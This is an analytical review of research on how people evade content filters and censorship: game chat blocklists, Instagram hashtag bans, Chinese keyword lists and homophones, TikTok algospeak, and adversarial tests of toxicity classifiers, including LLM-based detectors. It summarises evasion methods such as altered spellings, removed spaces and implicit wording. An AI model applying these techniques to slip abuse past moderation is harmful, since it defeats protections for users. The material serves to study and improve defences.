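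This fits the idea that a filter increases the number of variants without reducing the amount of abuse. But the two games have different players and different slang, and 25 matches of each is a small sample. Dota 2 players also wrote about as much text as League of Legends players but spread it over 1,934 lines of chat rather than 956, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the filter. A stronger test would compare the same game before and after its developer introduced a filter.

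In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) analysed 620,045 posts about video games on Reddit and the Chinese social network Weibo. About 44% of the posts came from communities devoted to romance games aimed at women. Of the distinct toxic expressions they extracted from toxic posts in those communities, 39.9% on Weibo and 22.8% on Reddit contained slang, abbreviations, substituted characters or emoji. Heavier moderation on Weibo might explain the gap, but so might differences in language and fan culture.

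Most of these expressions were slang, which people also use to show that they belong to a group. Substituted characters, the clearest sign of an attempt to get past a filter, made up only 5.0% of the expressions on Weibo and 0.3% on Reddit. Both figures could be too low, because the analysis began with posts that a classifier had recognised as toxic and would have left out any disguised well enough to fool it.

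### Allowlists that players got around

Because players keep finding words that a blocklist lacks, designers of children's games have tried allowing only harmless words. Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007), by Randy Farmer, who helped design several early virtual worlds, describes some of these attempts. In 1996 Disney asked Farmer's company for advice on an online world where no child would ever be harassed, "even if they don't know they are being harassed". Someone at a meeting about the project proposed letting children build sentences from a list of safe words.

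Disney's project manager had already tried this on KA-Worlds, an earlier project meant to connect children in hospital. The developers spent weeks building menus of harmless words, including animals and objects. The first 14-year-old boy to try the system built a crude double entendre about a giraffe and a rabbit within minutes, and the team abandoned the idea.

The developers had approved the words, but no one could review every sentence that players could build from them. Six menus of 50 words each contain only 300 words to check, but they can produce 50^6 sentences, or about 15.6 billion. A blocklist of bad sentences would face the same problem as a blocklist of bad license plates.

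Disney later allowed only complete, pre-written sentences. In Toontown, an online game for children, players chose them from a menu called SpeedChat. Two players could also chat freely if one gave the other a secret code, which Disney expected children to exchange in person, for example at school. The menu had no sentence for passing on a code.

Then Toontown gave players houses with furniture they could move. Every item on SpeedChat's menu was still harmless, but players began getting around the menu by arranging furniture into one letter or number at a time, while another player wrote each one down and confirmed it with a stock phrase. Farmer had warned Disney about this kind of workaround in 1996, when a designer suggested letting children push stone blocks around.

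This was extremely slow, but a pair of players only had to do it once, and after that they could type whatever they liked. Players also copied the method from each other. *Ubiquity of Communication* (Schneier, 2007) quotes a page of instructions written by players, which advised looking for people with lots of picture frames in their houses, because they were usually hoping to exchange codes.

LEGO Universe, an online building game, had people check everything. Its developers had first tried to write software to detect penises in players' models. Megan Fox, who worked on the game, called this "utterly impossible at any scale" in MCV's *Former Lego dev*. Players hid the shapes where the software couldn't detect them, made them visible from only one angle, or spread them across several models.

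The company therefore sent screenshots of every model to human moderators, who had to approve it before other players could see it. Fox recalled that the moderators were the game's largest running cost. This works like an allowlist that people extend one model at a time. Because moderators judge the finished model, they can catch harmless parts that form something obscene, but a shape spread across several models could still be hard to spot. Roblox handles billions of chat messages a day, so it could not have people check each one before it appears.

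None of these accounts includes a miss rate. Designers are also more likely to remember and retell dramatic failures than years of uneventful filtering. One boy's success proves that the word menus could fail, but not that most children would have misused them. Toontown's menu may have prevented nearly all the abuse that open chat would have allowed, even though it couldn't stop determined strangers from exchanging codes.

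### The motive to evade

The official forum for the online game Guild Wars 2 had a blocklist that replaced swearwords with "kitten". Albert, who studied how game developers try to reduce abuse, read the forum at length and had "never seen anyone actively try to get around the word filter".

Albert suggests two reasons. Readers could still tell what the writer meant, which a row of asterisks often makes difficult, so the writer had little to gain from disguising the word. The replacement was also funny, which made arguments less heated.

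When players have less reason to evade a filter, its miss rate can fall even if the blocklist stays the same. Suppose 1,000 players type a listed swearword, and the filter replaces it with asterisks. If 300 of them try again with a disguised spelling, and half of the disguises pass, there are 150 misses in 1,300 attempts, or about 12%. If the filter replaces the word with "kitten" instead, and only 20 players try again, there are 10 misses in 1,020 attempts, or about 1%.

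But Albert's account is one reader's impression, without counts. Albert could easily have missed an unfamiliar code word, and moderators may have deleted posts that evaded the filter. People also have more time to choose their words on a forum than in the middle of a match, so the kittens may not explain the contrast with League of Legends. A developer could test this by showing asterisks to half its players and a comic replacement to the other half, then comparing how often each group tries altered spellings.

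In 2026 Roblox adopted a similar approach, rewriting some blocked messages in politer language. PocketGamer.biz gives the example of "Hurry tf up!", which becomes "Hurry up!". In other experiments by the company, warnings and temporary chat bans reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties resulting from abuse reports by 6%, according to 01net's *Roblox Launches Real-Time Chat Rephrasing to Maintain Civility and Gameplay Flow*. The drop in penalties suggests that users behaved a little better, since a drop in filtered messages alone could mean that they had become better at evasion.

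These effects are small, so reducing players' motive to evade a filter probably can't replace a good filter. It also helps less with some kinds of content. A player who swears in frustration may be content with "kitten", because everyone still knows what it means. But if a player wants a child's phone number, a rewording that removes the number leaves them with a reason to try again.

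## Studies over time: banned hashtags and censored words

An audit tests a filter over a few days or months. To find out whether evasion grows, researchers need a record of what people wrote before a ban and for years afterwards. Hashtags, which are labels after a # sign that let strangers search for posts, provide such a record because they are public, dated and easy to count.

### Instagram's ban of 2012

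In February 2012 the Huffington Post published an exposé of Tumblr blogs that encouraged eating disorders. By May, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had announced measures against such content, as Gerrard recounts in *Beyond the hashtag* (2018). Instagram stopped returning search results for some hashtags and, for others, showed a warning with links to sources of help before the results. It did not delete the posts, and users could still add the tags to new ones.

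*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) follows 17 moderated tags through about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users altered the tags by, for example, doubling a letter or swapping one vowel for another. Chancellor and colleagues counted 672 variants, an average of about 40 per tag. One tag had 107, according to Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*.

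The variants also drifted away from the original spellings over time. The distance between two spellings is the number of letters added, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. For the invented insult "drom", "dromm" is at distance one and "drahmm" at distance three. The trend lines had an R² of 0.20 to 0.34, so the date accounted for about a fifth to a third of the variation in distance.

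Users could produce this drift, which looks like an arms race, without reacting to the filter at all. Only 434 strings are one edit away from an eight-letter tag, and most of them are awkward or unreadable. Once other people have taken the good ones, anyone who wants a new spelling has to make more edits. Rare spellings, which are probably more elaborate, also tend to turn up later than common ones in any growing collection, even if people's habits stay the same.

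The filter was not strictly fixed, either. Gerrard notes that the set of restricted terms varied from day to day and that none of the three companies published a full list. If Instagram restricted some variants during the study, part of the drift may have been a response to those restrictions.

The number of disguises is probably lower than 672, because some of the variants are ordinary inflections or translations of the original word that people would have used even without a ban.

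### Did the ban make things worse?

Use of the banned tags fell by an average of 52%, with a range of 13% to 78%, so people had not stopped using them, although Chancellor says in Georgia Tech's announcement that they "pretty much stopped using the banned terms". The figures are also mixed on the claim in the rest of the announcement's headline, "It Makes It Worse". Variants attracted an average of 70% fewer posts than the original tags, although a few families of variants far outgrew their originals. Posts with variants received 30% more likes and 15% more comments each.

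A rough calculation combines these averages. Suppose a tag had 1,000 posts a month before the ban, with 100 likes each.

| | Posts | Likes per post | Total likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tag before the ban | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Original tag after the ban | 480 | 100 | 48,000 |
| Its variants after the ban | 300 | 130 | 39,000 |
| Total after the ban | 780 | 112 | 87,000 |

This assumes that the variants' volume was 70% below the tag's old level. If it was 70% below the reduced level, the variants would add only 144 posts, for a total of 624. Either way, an average tag would lose more posts than its variants gained, and total likes would fall even though each variant drew a livelier response. The headline could still hold for the few families whose variants outgrew the original tag.

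None of these changes can be attributed to the ban with confidence, because there was no control group of similar tags that Instagram did not restrict. Instagram was growing quickly, so use of the tags might have risen without the ban, in which case the 52% fall understates the ban's effect. If the tags were already losing popularity, the fall overstates it.

The higher number of likes has at least two possible explanations. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested that users had more to look at because a search now brought up dozens of similar tags. But the people who learned the variants may also have been the most committed members, who had always liked each other's posts more. Posts with variants also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often. This could be because casual users left, or because the ban pushed vulnerable people into a harsher community.

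The ban hid posts that had only a banned tag from Instagram searches, but posts that had a variant still appeared. On the rough figures above, 300 of 780 posts, or 38%, would have remained findable. This corresponds to a miss rate, but it is a single figure for the years after the ban, so the study is better evidence that the number of variants that got past the ban grew than that the miss rate kept rising.

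### Users who stopped using hashtags

A platform that moderates hashtags depends on its users to label their own posts, and they can remove those labels whenever they like. This dependence is reasonable because pictures are hard to classify. Gerrard gives the example of Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose automatic tagging system labelled pictures of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym" in 2015.

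Gerrard opened new accounts on Instagram and Tumblr to find posts without relying on tags. Instagram restricted searches for hashtags but not for people, so she searched usernames and profiles for terms related to eating disorders. She found 96 accounts, 74 of them public. On Tumblr she followed topics related to eating disorders and studied 50 of the blogs the site recommended.

| | Posts examined | Posts with any hashtag | Share |
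|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1,612 | 561 | 35% |
| Tumblr | 1,000 | 218 | 22% |
| Both | 2,612 | 779 | 30% |

Members recognised each other by other signs, such as numbers and abbreviations in their profiles and a particular style of photograph. Many profiles also carried a disclaimer that the owner was not promoting anything, which Gerrard reads partly as a message to moderators. Some users told their followers about a backup account in case the platform closed the main one. Gerrard took a long time to learn these signals, whereas a commercial moderator has a few seconds to judge a post.

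Users did not always need even these signals, because the platforms themselves recommended content. When Gerrard followed one eating disorder as a topic on Tumblr, the site promised to deliver "all the best things" about it. Pinterest sent almost daily emails recommending similar material, though Gerrard had posted nothing and followed no one there.

Gerrard attributes the missing hashtags to users' awareness of moderation. That is plausible, but she had no count from before 2012 for comparison. Many people never tag their posts, so 70% of these posts might have been untagged even without a ban. She also found the Instagram accounts through words in their profiles, so the sample leaves out people who also avoided those words.

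If users did abandon tags, though, counting variant tags is a poor way to measure evasion. A researcher would see fewer variants and might conclude that the ban was working, while the same people went on posting. Video gives users more ways to hide meaning. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes coded images and sounds that can replace text altogether and whose meanings change quickly. Korean pop imagery, for example, was less commonly associated with such videos before the early 2020s. Even a classifier that labeled older videos perfectly would not have learned that association from them.

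### Reading the censors' lists in China

Researchers studying Instagram had to infer what the company restricted. In China, a few managed to read the blocklists themselves.

TOM-Skype, a Chinese version of the Skype chat and calling program, checked messages for banned words on the user's own computer, so every copy of the program needed the word list. In *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*, Knockel, Crandall and Saia (2011) broke the encryption that protected it. Older versions of the program downloaded a list of 442 words that had apparently not changed for seven weeks, while the list for newer versions changed substantially within days of the researchers' first download. A record of what users of each version typed would have made a good natural experiment for comparing a fixed filter with a changing one, but the researchers had only the lists.

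The lists included words that users had coined to avoid earlier censorship. One sounded like "six four", the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown on 4 June 1989. Another, "Oscar best actor winner", was a nickname for Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, who had appeared to cry insincerely on television. Knockel and colleagues conjectured that content with a new coinage spreads relatively freely until the censors learn of the coinage and add it to the list. They also pointed out that some terms have too many possible substitutes for adding them to a list to work well. For example, writers on Chinese forums had replaced 64 with "32 + 32" and "8 squared".

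The researchers also conjectured that censorship works despite evasion. Some listed phrases came word for word from instructions for protesters in 2011. A search for one such phrase on the American version of Google, which did not censor its results for China, found only nine pages. This suggests that the document had not spread far. But the researchers also found copies in which the listed phrases had been reworded or broken up with dashes, which an exact search would miss. They offered both conjectures for others to test.

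For *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues went on downloading such lists from TOM-Skype and a rival program, Sina UC, every day for more than a year and a half. They collected 4,256 different keywords, of which only 138 (3.2%) appeared on both companies' lists. The government apparently gave companies general guidance and left them to choose the words. Some choices were extremely broad, including the Chinese words for "Internet" and "Chinese people".

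The companies also varied in how quickly they updated their lists. They added some keywords within a day of the event they referred to and others weeks or months later, and they never added keywords for some events that clearly worried the government. Until a company adds a new coinage to its list, the filter is effectively fixed, and everyone who copies the coinage gets through.

These lists include only the variants that censors noticed, so they give a minimum for the number in use but not the share that censors missed. Changes in company policy could also obscure any change in users' behaviour, because the number of blocked messages could fall sharply even if users typed the same things. In September 2012 Sina UC cut four of its five lists to a single keyword each, which seems to have ended its censorship of chat messages. By then, the newest versions of TOM-Skype had nearly stopped blocking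 messages, but still reported those that contained words on a separate surveillance list.

### Homophones on Weibo

*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) compared plain and disguised versions of the same Weibo posts. Many Chinese characters share a sound, so a writer can replace a censored word with characters that sound the same but mean something else or nothing. Users already did this by hand, but the researchers' program chose at random from 20 candidates each time, so censors would gain little by blocking any one of them.

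The researchers selected 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored. They posted each one twice from newly created accounts, once in its original wording and once with homophones, and checked every minute for 48 hours whether each version was still up.

| | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Appeared on the site | 552 (91%) | 576 (95%) |
| Deleted individually within 48 hours | 31 | 177 |
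| Gone for any reason after 48 hours | 226 | 239 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 (54%) | 337 (55%) |

The paper's summary reports that altered posts stayed up three times as long as originals, but this is true only of posts that Weibo deleted individually. Those lasted an average of 3.9 hours with homophones and 1.3 hours without. The comparison covers 177 altered posts and just 31 originals. It leaves out another 62 altered posts and 195 originals, most of which seem to have vanished because Weibo shut down the accounts.

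After two days, the share of published posts that censors had removed showed no statistically significant difference between plain posts and those disguised with homophones. The homophones may have delayed removal, and a few extra hours could matter for news of a protest. But the miss rate depends on when one measures it. It was 91% for plain posts and 95% for altered ones if every post that appeared on the site counts as a miss, and about 54% and 55% if only posts that survived for two days count.

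The high figures for plain posts are surprising because Weibo had previously censored all of them. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that the censors were lenient because the new accounts had no followers and much of the news was old. More recent posts were indeed more likely to disappear. This leniency left little room for homophones to improve a post's chances of staying up. If a popular account had posted about a fresh topic, the homophones might have helped much more, or human censors might have noticed them sooner.

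To test whether people could understand the altered posts, the researchers paid 22 Chinese speakers to read them, three to a post, and told them in advance that some words were homophones. The readers reported difficulty in only 3% of 1,824 readings, and at least two of the three readers understood the post in 605 of 608 cases. However, they could name all the words that the homophones had replaced in only 30% of readings, and at least half of the words in 60%. Readers could usually follow a post without identifying every name in it, which is enough for a complaint about corruption in general but not for an accusation against a particular official.

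The researchers also estimated that the substitutes for an average censored word would match about 47,000 innocent posts a day. If Weibo automatically blocked the substitutes for all 422 censored words, it would block nearly 20 million of the roughly 100 million posts that users wrote each day. The true number could be lower, because this total counts a post more than once if it matches several words. Human review would take over 15 hours a day for each word, assuming that a censor can read 50 posts a minute. For all 422 words, that would be about 6,600 hours a day, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts.

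Random substitution avoids the main weakness of copying, which is that one new blocklist entry stops every copy. But people who choose their own substitutes tend to settle on amusing ones. Earlier research cited by Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues found that substitutes invented by people were more entertaining than software-generated ones, but easier for a program to decode.

### Coded words on TikTok

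On the video app TikTok, many people replace words they think will get a video removed or hidden, such as using "unalive" for "kill". Researchers call this vocabulary algospeak, and *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) treats its use as a trade-off between escaping detection and remaining understandable.

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed users about why they use coded words. The users were mostly trying to avoid penalties for harmless videos on subjects that TikTok seemed not to want. In such videos, a user disguises a word to get around a false alarm, real or feared, rather than to hide a violation. A researcher who counted every coded word as a violation that the filter missed would therefore overestimate the miss rate, perhaps greatly.

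The interviews also suggest that coded words helped people avoid penalties, but the users could judge only from their own videos. If a video with a coded word stays up, its maker may credit the code, though the video might have stayed up with the plain word too. Testing this would require posting matched videos, some with the coded word and some with the plain one, as the Weibo researchers did with text.

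TikTok users also have to guess which words are forbidden. *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*, points out that video makers have no public list to check their scripts against. They therefore avoid obvious subjects, such as drugs and self-harm, and neighbouring ones, such as mental health and race. Some invent substitute words, and others say nothing. A study of new vocabulary will miss the second group because it records only the substitutes.

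### Can a leaky filter still work?

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that a filter can achieve its purpose even if anyone who tries can get around it. In *Censored* (2018), her book on the Chinese internet, she describes censorship as a tax on information instead of a ban. Slow websites, missing search results and deleted posts create what she calls friction, the extra time and effort needed to find information.

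In *Molly Roberts on Censored* (Chen, 2020), Roberts says friction works because people everywhere are busy and usually not very interested in politics, so even a small inconvenience can greatly reduce what they read. Friction also has advantages over an open ban backed by threats. People have to know what is forbidden before they can fear the punishment, and a visible ban makes some of them angry, whereas a slow page might just be a technical fault. Incomplete censorship also lets businesses reach the outside world and lets the central government hear about local corruption.

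Roberts's main evidence concerns virtual private networks (VPNs), software that lets people in China reach blocked foreign sites. According to APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, relatively few people use VPNs, and those who do are mostly young, educated and interested in international politics. Most others aren't afraid to use a VPN but don't think it's worth the trouble.

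Demand for VPNs rises when people have a stronger reason to get around censorship. Downloads jumped after the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin, when people wanted news of the disaster, and in September 2014, when China blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. Many of the new users had only wanted their usual entertainment, but once they could get past the firewall, they began to visit banned political sites too.

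Instagram's hashtag ban fits the friction argument fairly well. The company deleted nothing and users could still type the banned tags, but use of the tags fell by half on average, and variants typically didn't make up the loss. Gerrard suspects that hashtag bans are meant to protect curious newcomers rather than stop established members. A newcomer who searches for the plain word and finds nothing may give up, while a member already knows where to look. The TikTok interviews also support this argument, since Klug and colleagues found that coded words often made it harder to make good videos.

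Friction can also raise the miss rate. Suppose 1,000 people a month want to post a message with a forbidden word.

| | Plain attempts, all blocked | Variant attempts | Variants that pass | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 21% |
| Second month | 0 | 400 | 300 | 75% |

Suppose 1,000 people want to post a blocked word. In the first month, all of them try the plain word. When the filter blocks it, 600 give up and 400 try a variant, and 300 of the variants get through. By the second month, everyone knows that the plain word fails, so the 600 don't try to post and the 400 start with a variant. Again 300 messages get through, so the filter still keeps out 70% of what people wanted to post. But the miss rate has risen from 21% of attempts (300 of 1,400) to 75% (300 of 400), and an operator who tracked only that rate would wrongly conclude that the filter was failing.

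However, comparing misspelled words to VPNs may be misleading. Each person who wants a VPN has to find one, install it and often pay for it. A misspelling takes effort to discover, but after that anyone can type it without extra effort. If the filter never changes, it should hinder people less as the misspelling becomes common knowledge, unless newcomers keep arriving who haven't heard of it. Recommendations can even remove the need to know the misspelling. Pinterest, for example, began emailing Gerrard material that a newcomer would have had to search for.

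Roberts's evidence is also about what people read. She told Chen that she could not say much about how censorship affects opinions or actions. A censor who wants most citizens to remain uninformed can tolerate a few who find out. Friction offers much less protection if a single determined person can do serious harm, because that person will make the extra effort to get around it.

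## Experiments: people against text classifiers, fixed and retrained

Operators rarely leave a filter unchanged for years, so it is hard to separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of filter changes using records of hashtags and banned words. Experimenters can keep a classifier fixed or retrain it on a schedule, and record every attempt.

### Early attacks on fixed classifiers

Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (February 2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine toxic phrases from Perspective's demonstration website and altered the abusive words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or inserting dots or spaces. The scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. The researchers knew nothing about the model except the score it gave each attempt.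 An alteration that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so users could have compiled a shared dictionary of them.

These nine successes don't give a miss rate, because Hosseini and colleagues did not report how many alterations failed. They did find that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran a more systematic test. They rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from earlier research and automatically altered the hateful messages in each test set. They measured performance with the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the detector found nothing. They also retrained each detector on altered examples.

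| Alteration | Two character-based detectors: fixed | Retrained | Five word-based detectors: fixed | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.43–0.76 | – |
| Swapped letters | 0.55–0.60 | 0.71 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.35–0.67 |
| Digits for letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.33–0.77 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |

A word-based detector gets no information from a spelling it has never seen, and it treats a message without spaces as one long unknown word. Retraining can't fix the second problem, because every such message is a different unknown word. The character-based detectors use short runs of letters, many of which stay the same when a word is misspelled or the spaces are removed.

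Later versions of Perspective handled the 2017 alterations much better. When Gröndahl and colleagues resubmitted the nine altered phrases in 2018, eight scored between 53% and 94%, and the other scored 38%. But a new method, which removed the spaces and added one friendly word, brought all nine below 40%, the level below which Perspective called a comment unlikely to be toxic.

*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) reports that by 2022 Perspective scored the phrase with "idiiot" at 88%, up from 20% in 2017. Ye, Le and Lee also tested Perspective on 1,339 toxic sentences, replacing one important word in each with an altered spelling that people had used online. Perspective caught 81% of the original sentences and 67% of the altered ones. The effect was much smaller than in 2017, partly because nobody had picked out the alterations that worked best.

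Jigsaw has since developed a model that reads text character by character. In *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), Lees, Sorensen and colleagues disguised up to half the letters in a set of comments. The new model outperformed the older ones at every level of disguise, but it still got worse as more letters were disguised. After training on comments with 30% of their letters disguised, it recovered completely.

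Larger language models still miss a lot of hostile text when someone rewrites it to evade them. In *Harder to Defend* (2026), rewritten Chinese insults got past detectors based on GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 about 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the type of disguise. Making the insults more implicit produced most of the gain in evasion, and altering the characters added only a little. Twitch's AutoMod similarly missed most hate that contained no slurs.

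### Spellings that people really use

Software-generated misspellings may be a poor guide to what people type, so for *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected altered spellings from more than 18 million sentences that people had written on Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia, news sites and elsewhere. Their program grouped words that sound alike, treating lookalike characters such as 1 and l as the same, and kept those within a few edits of each other. It found over 600,000 altered spellings.

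They compared these spellings with three kinds of machine-made alteration. For each toxic sentence, a program found the words that most influenced the classifier and tried replacing them until the label changed or it ran out of candidates. The table gives the share of sentences that got through, averaged over two classifiers and three types of abuse. Normalisation here includes a spelling corrector.

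| Source of alterations | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real users' spellings | 80% | 74% |
| Machine-made typos | 81% | 66% |
| Machine-made accents | 54% | 11% |
| Machine-made lookalike letters | 51% | 2% |

Without normalisation, the machine-made typos got past the classifiers as well as people's real altered spellings did. When the filter tried to restore the standard spellings, the real ones got past it more often, since they follow no fixed set of rules that a corrector could reverse. When the program could choose from both kinds, 83% of sentences got past one classifier and 91% got past the other, even with normalisation.

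Because the program could try many spellings of each sentence, these percentages are closer to the chance of at least one miss than to the miss rate for a single attempt. Le and colleagues measured both on Perspective. The service caught 95% of 200 toxic texts in their original form, 90% when a quarter of the words had randomly chosen real misspellings, and 82% when half did. When the program searched for alterations that worked, Perspective caught only 12%. Someone who picks a common misspelling without testing it is therefore much less of a threat to the filter than someone who tests one version after another.

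Le and colleagues also found that retraining helped. Training a classifier on altered spellings from a separate collection of news comments cut the success rate of altered spellings written by people from 75% to 35% on average. A classifier that judged words by their sound cut it to 10%. But when the attacker could also use machine-made typos, many of which change the sound, at least 86% of sentences got past the sound-based classifier in two of the three tests.

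Another approach is to detect the disguise itself. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to mark disguised words in five languages, with an F1 score of 0.88. The same software generated the disguises for training and testing, so the score would probably be lower on spellings that people invent. In Korean, a classifier trained on disguised text still misjudged 27% of items disguised by sound and 36% of those with inserted symbols and emoji, according to *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025).

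A disguised word is also not necessarily a violation. People write "democRATs" to make a point, not to get past a filter. Such spellings can still help identify negative posts. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that 67% of the tweets found by searching Twitter for "democrats" were negative, and that the share rose to 87% when the search included altered spellings.

### When readers stop understanding

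Evaders gain nothing from a disguise that their readers can't decode. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* tries to measure where that happens. The researchers wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. They altered one to five words in each statement in seven ways, including changed spellings, emoji, abbreviations and code words, which gave 700 altered statements.

Seven language models then judged whether each statement contained misinformation and, as stand-ins for readers, tried to reconstruct the original words. For each type of disguise, the researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the results and estimated how many altered words it took to reduce detection to 50%, and how many to reduce understanding to 50%.

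Code words lost the readers first. Understanding fell to half after about 0.5 to 1.2 code words, depending on the model, while detection fell to half only after 1.7 to 3.7. The paper proposes that an evader should maximise

share who understand × (1 − chance of detection).

For GPT-4o-mini, a single code word left 40% of the replaced words recoverable, and the fitted curve implies that about 7% of statements escaped detection. Multiplying the two gives about 3%. With four code words, 80% of statements escaped, but the curve for understanding was close to zero. No number of code words would have let many statements both escape detection and be understood by readers who didn't already know the code.

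When digits or symbols replaced letters, by contrast, the larger models could usually recover the words, but most of the detectors still recognised the misinformation with five words altered. Evasion was easier with misspellings that turned a word into another real word. For four of the seven models, detection fell to half after about 3 to 4 altered words, and the models could still understand the text beyond that point. The other three models lost the meaning after less than one altered word, while they were still detecting most of the misinformation.

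The point at which evasion stops being worthwhile therefore depends on the reader. People may read some disguised text better than the models do. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), people generally found and typed out toxic phrases accurately when typographic tricks hid them. The COVID-19 study had no human readers, and all of its statements came from 20 sentences on one subject.

### Retraining between rounds

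The experiments so far mostly used software to generate or select the alterations. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues had people write the messages and retrained the classifier on the ones that got through.

The researchers began with a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Paid online workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points and had two tries at each. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers trained a new classifier on those messages and the original data, then began the next round. From the second round on, a message had to be marked as safe by both the original classifier and the latest one.

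After three rounds, the task changed. Workers now saw part of a conversation and wrote an offensive reply, which the classifiers judged without seeing the conversation. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

The workers' average scores fell from 4.56 points to 2.56 and then 1.6, but rose to 2.89 when they could use the conversation.

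In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues ran a larger version with 20 trained annotators, paid £16 an hour over four months. In each of four rounds, the annotators wrote about 10,000 entries to trick a hate-speech classifier, which the researchers then retrained. Some entries were hateful, and others were harmless texts that the classifier might mistake for hate.

| Round | All entries misjudged | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries wrongly flagged |
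|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The overall error rate fell by half, but the share of hateful entries the classifier missed stopped falling after the second round. The later gains came entirely from fewer false alarms.

A change in what the annotators wrote can explain why the miss rate levelled off. The classifiers were worst at recognising "animosity" (subtle or implied abuse) and open support for hateful groups or events. Open support was rare, but animosity rose from 15% of hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4. If the classifier had kept its round 2 miss rate for each type of hate, the new mix alone would have raised the overall miss rate from 29.7% to 31.9%, almost exactly the round 4 figure.

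Half the entries in rounds 2 to 4 were small rewrites of other entries. Annotators wrote these rewrites without seeing the classifier's output, so the percentages for those rounds mix live attempts to fool the classifier with rewrites that nobody had tested on it.

### Why falling rates do not prove convergence

The rates could have fallen for reasons other than the classifier having fewer weaknesses, so these declines don't show that a few more rounds would have removed almost all of them.

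Dinan and colleagues allowed two tries per point, so the scores measure how often people succeeded quickly and don't show whether they could have succeeded with more tries. If each message has an independent 19% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 34% in two tries and 88% in ten.

The annotators also faced a new classifier each round and had to learn its weaknesses from scratch. Their success rate might have risen if they had spent longer on the same one.

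The classifier may also have learned the habits of particular annotators. Vidgen and colleagues found that performance dropped substantially when they tested it on entries by annotators whose work was not in the training data. Such entries made up about half of each later test set, but all the annotators had received the same training and instructions.

Success against one round's tricks also doesn't guarantee success against later ones. Retraining after round 1 raised the average F1 score on that round's test set from 0.45 to 0.90. On the round 4 test set, the first two classifiers both scored 0.61. The third and fourth scored 0.75 and 0.76, so the last retraining added little.

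Dinan's classifier had improved for three rounds, but it became much easier to fool once workers could reply to a conversation. This is the clearest evidence against expecting convergence.

### Fixed and retrained classifiers on the same messages

Dinan and colleagues ran every message through both the original classifier and the latest one, so the two classifiers' results are directly comparable. The table shows sums of the percentages they report.

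| Round | Passed the original classifier | Passed the latest retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | – |
| 2 | 76% | 32% |
| 3 | 83% | 19% |
| 4 (replies in a conversation) | 95% | 78% |

The figures for round 4, the last round, are doubtful. If about 77% of messages fooled both classifiers, as reported, workers with two tries per point should have averaged about 4.7 points, but their reported average was 2.89. That average would mean about 35% of messages fooled both. For the first three rounds, scores calculated from the reported percentages closely match the reported scores. Whichever percentage is right for round 4, far more messages got through than in round 3.

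In rounds 2 and 3, the retrained classifiers missed less than half as many messages as the fixed one. Exposure and the workers' skill were the same for both, so the difference comes from retraining. The fixed classifier already missed 74% of messages in the first round, before anyone had much time to study it, and only slightly more, 76%, in the second.

Exposure may not explain the later rise to 83%, because workers in round 3 also had to beat a much stronger classifier, which pushed them towards subtler messages. Among successful messages, the share with profanity fell from 2.6% in round 1 to 1.2% in round 3, and the share with the word "not" rose from 5.8% to 9.8%. Isolating the effect of exposure would have required a second group of workers who faced only the original classifier for several rounds, and neither experiment included one.

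The kind of retraining data also mattered. Dinan and colleagues collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. A classifier trained on all 3,000 scored 0.14 on the messages from round 3, while one trained on the 1,000 successful evasions from round 1 scored 0.32. An operator who retrains only on ordinary violations may therefore gain little protection against people who are trying to evade the filter.

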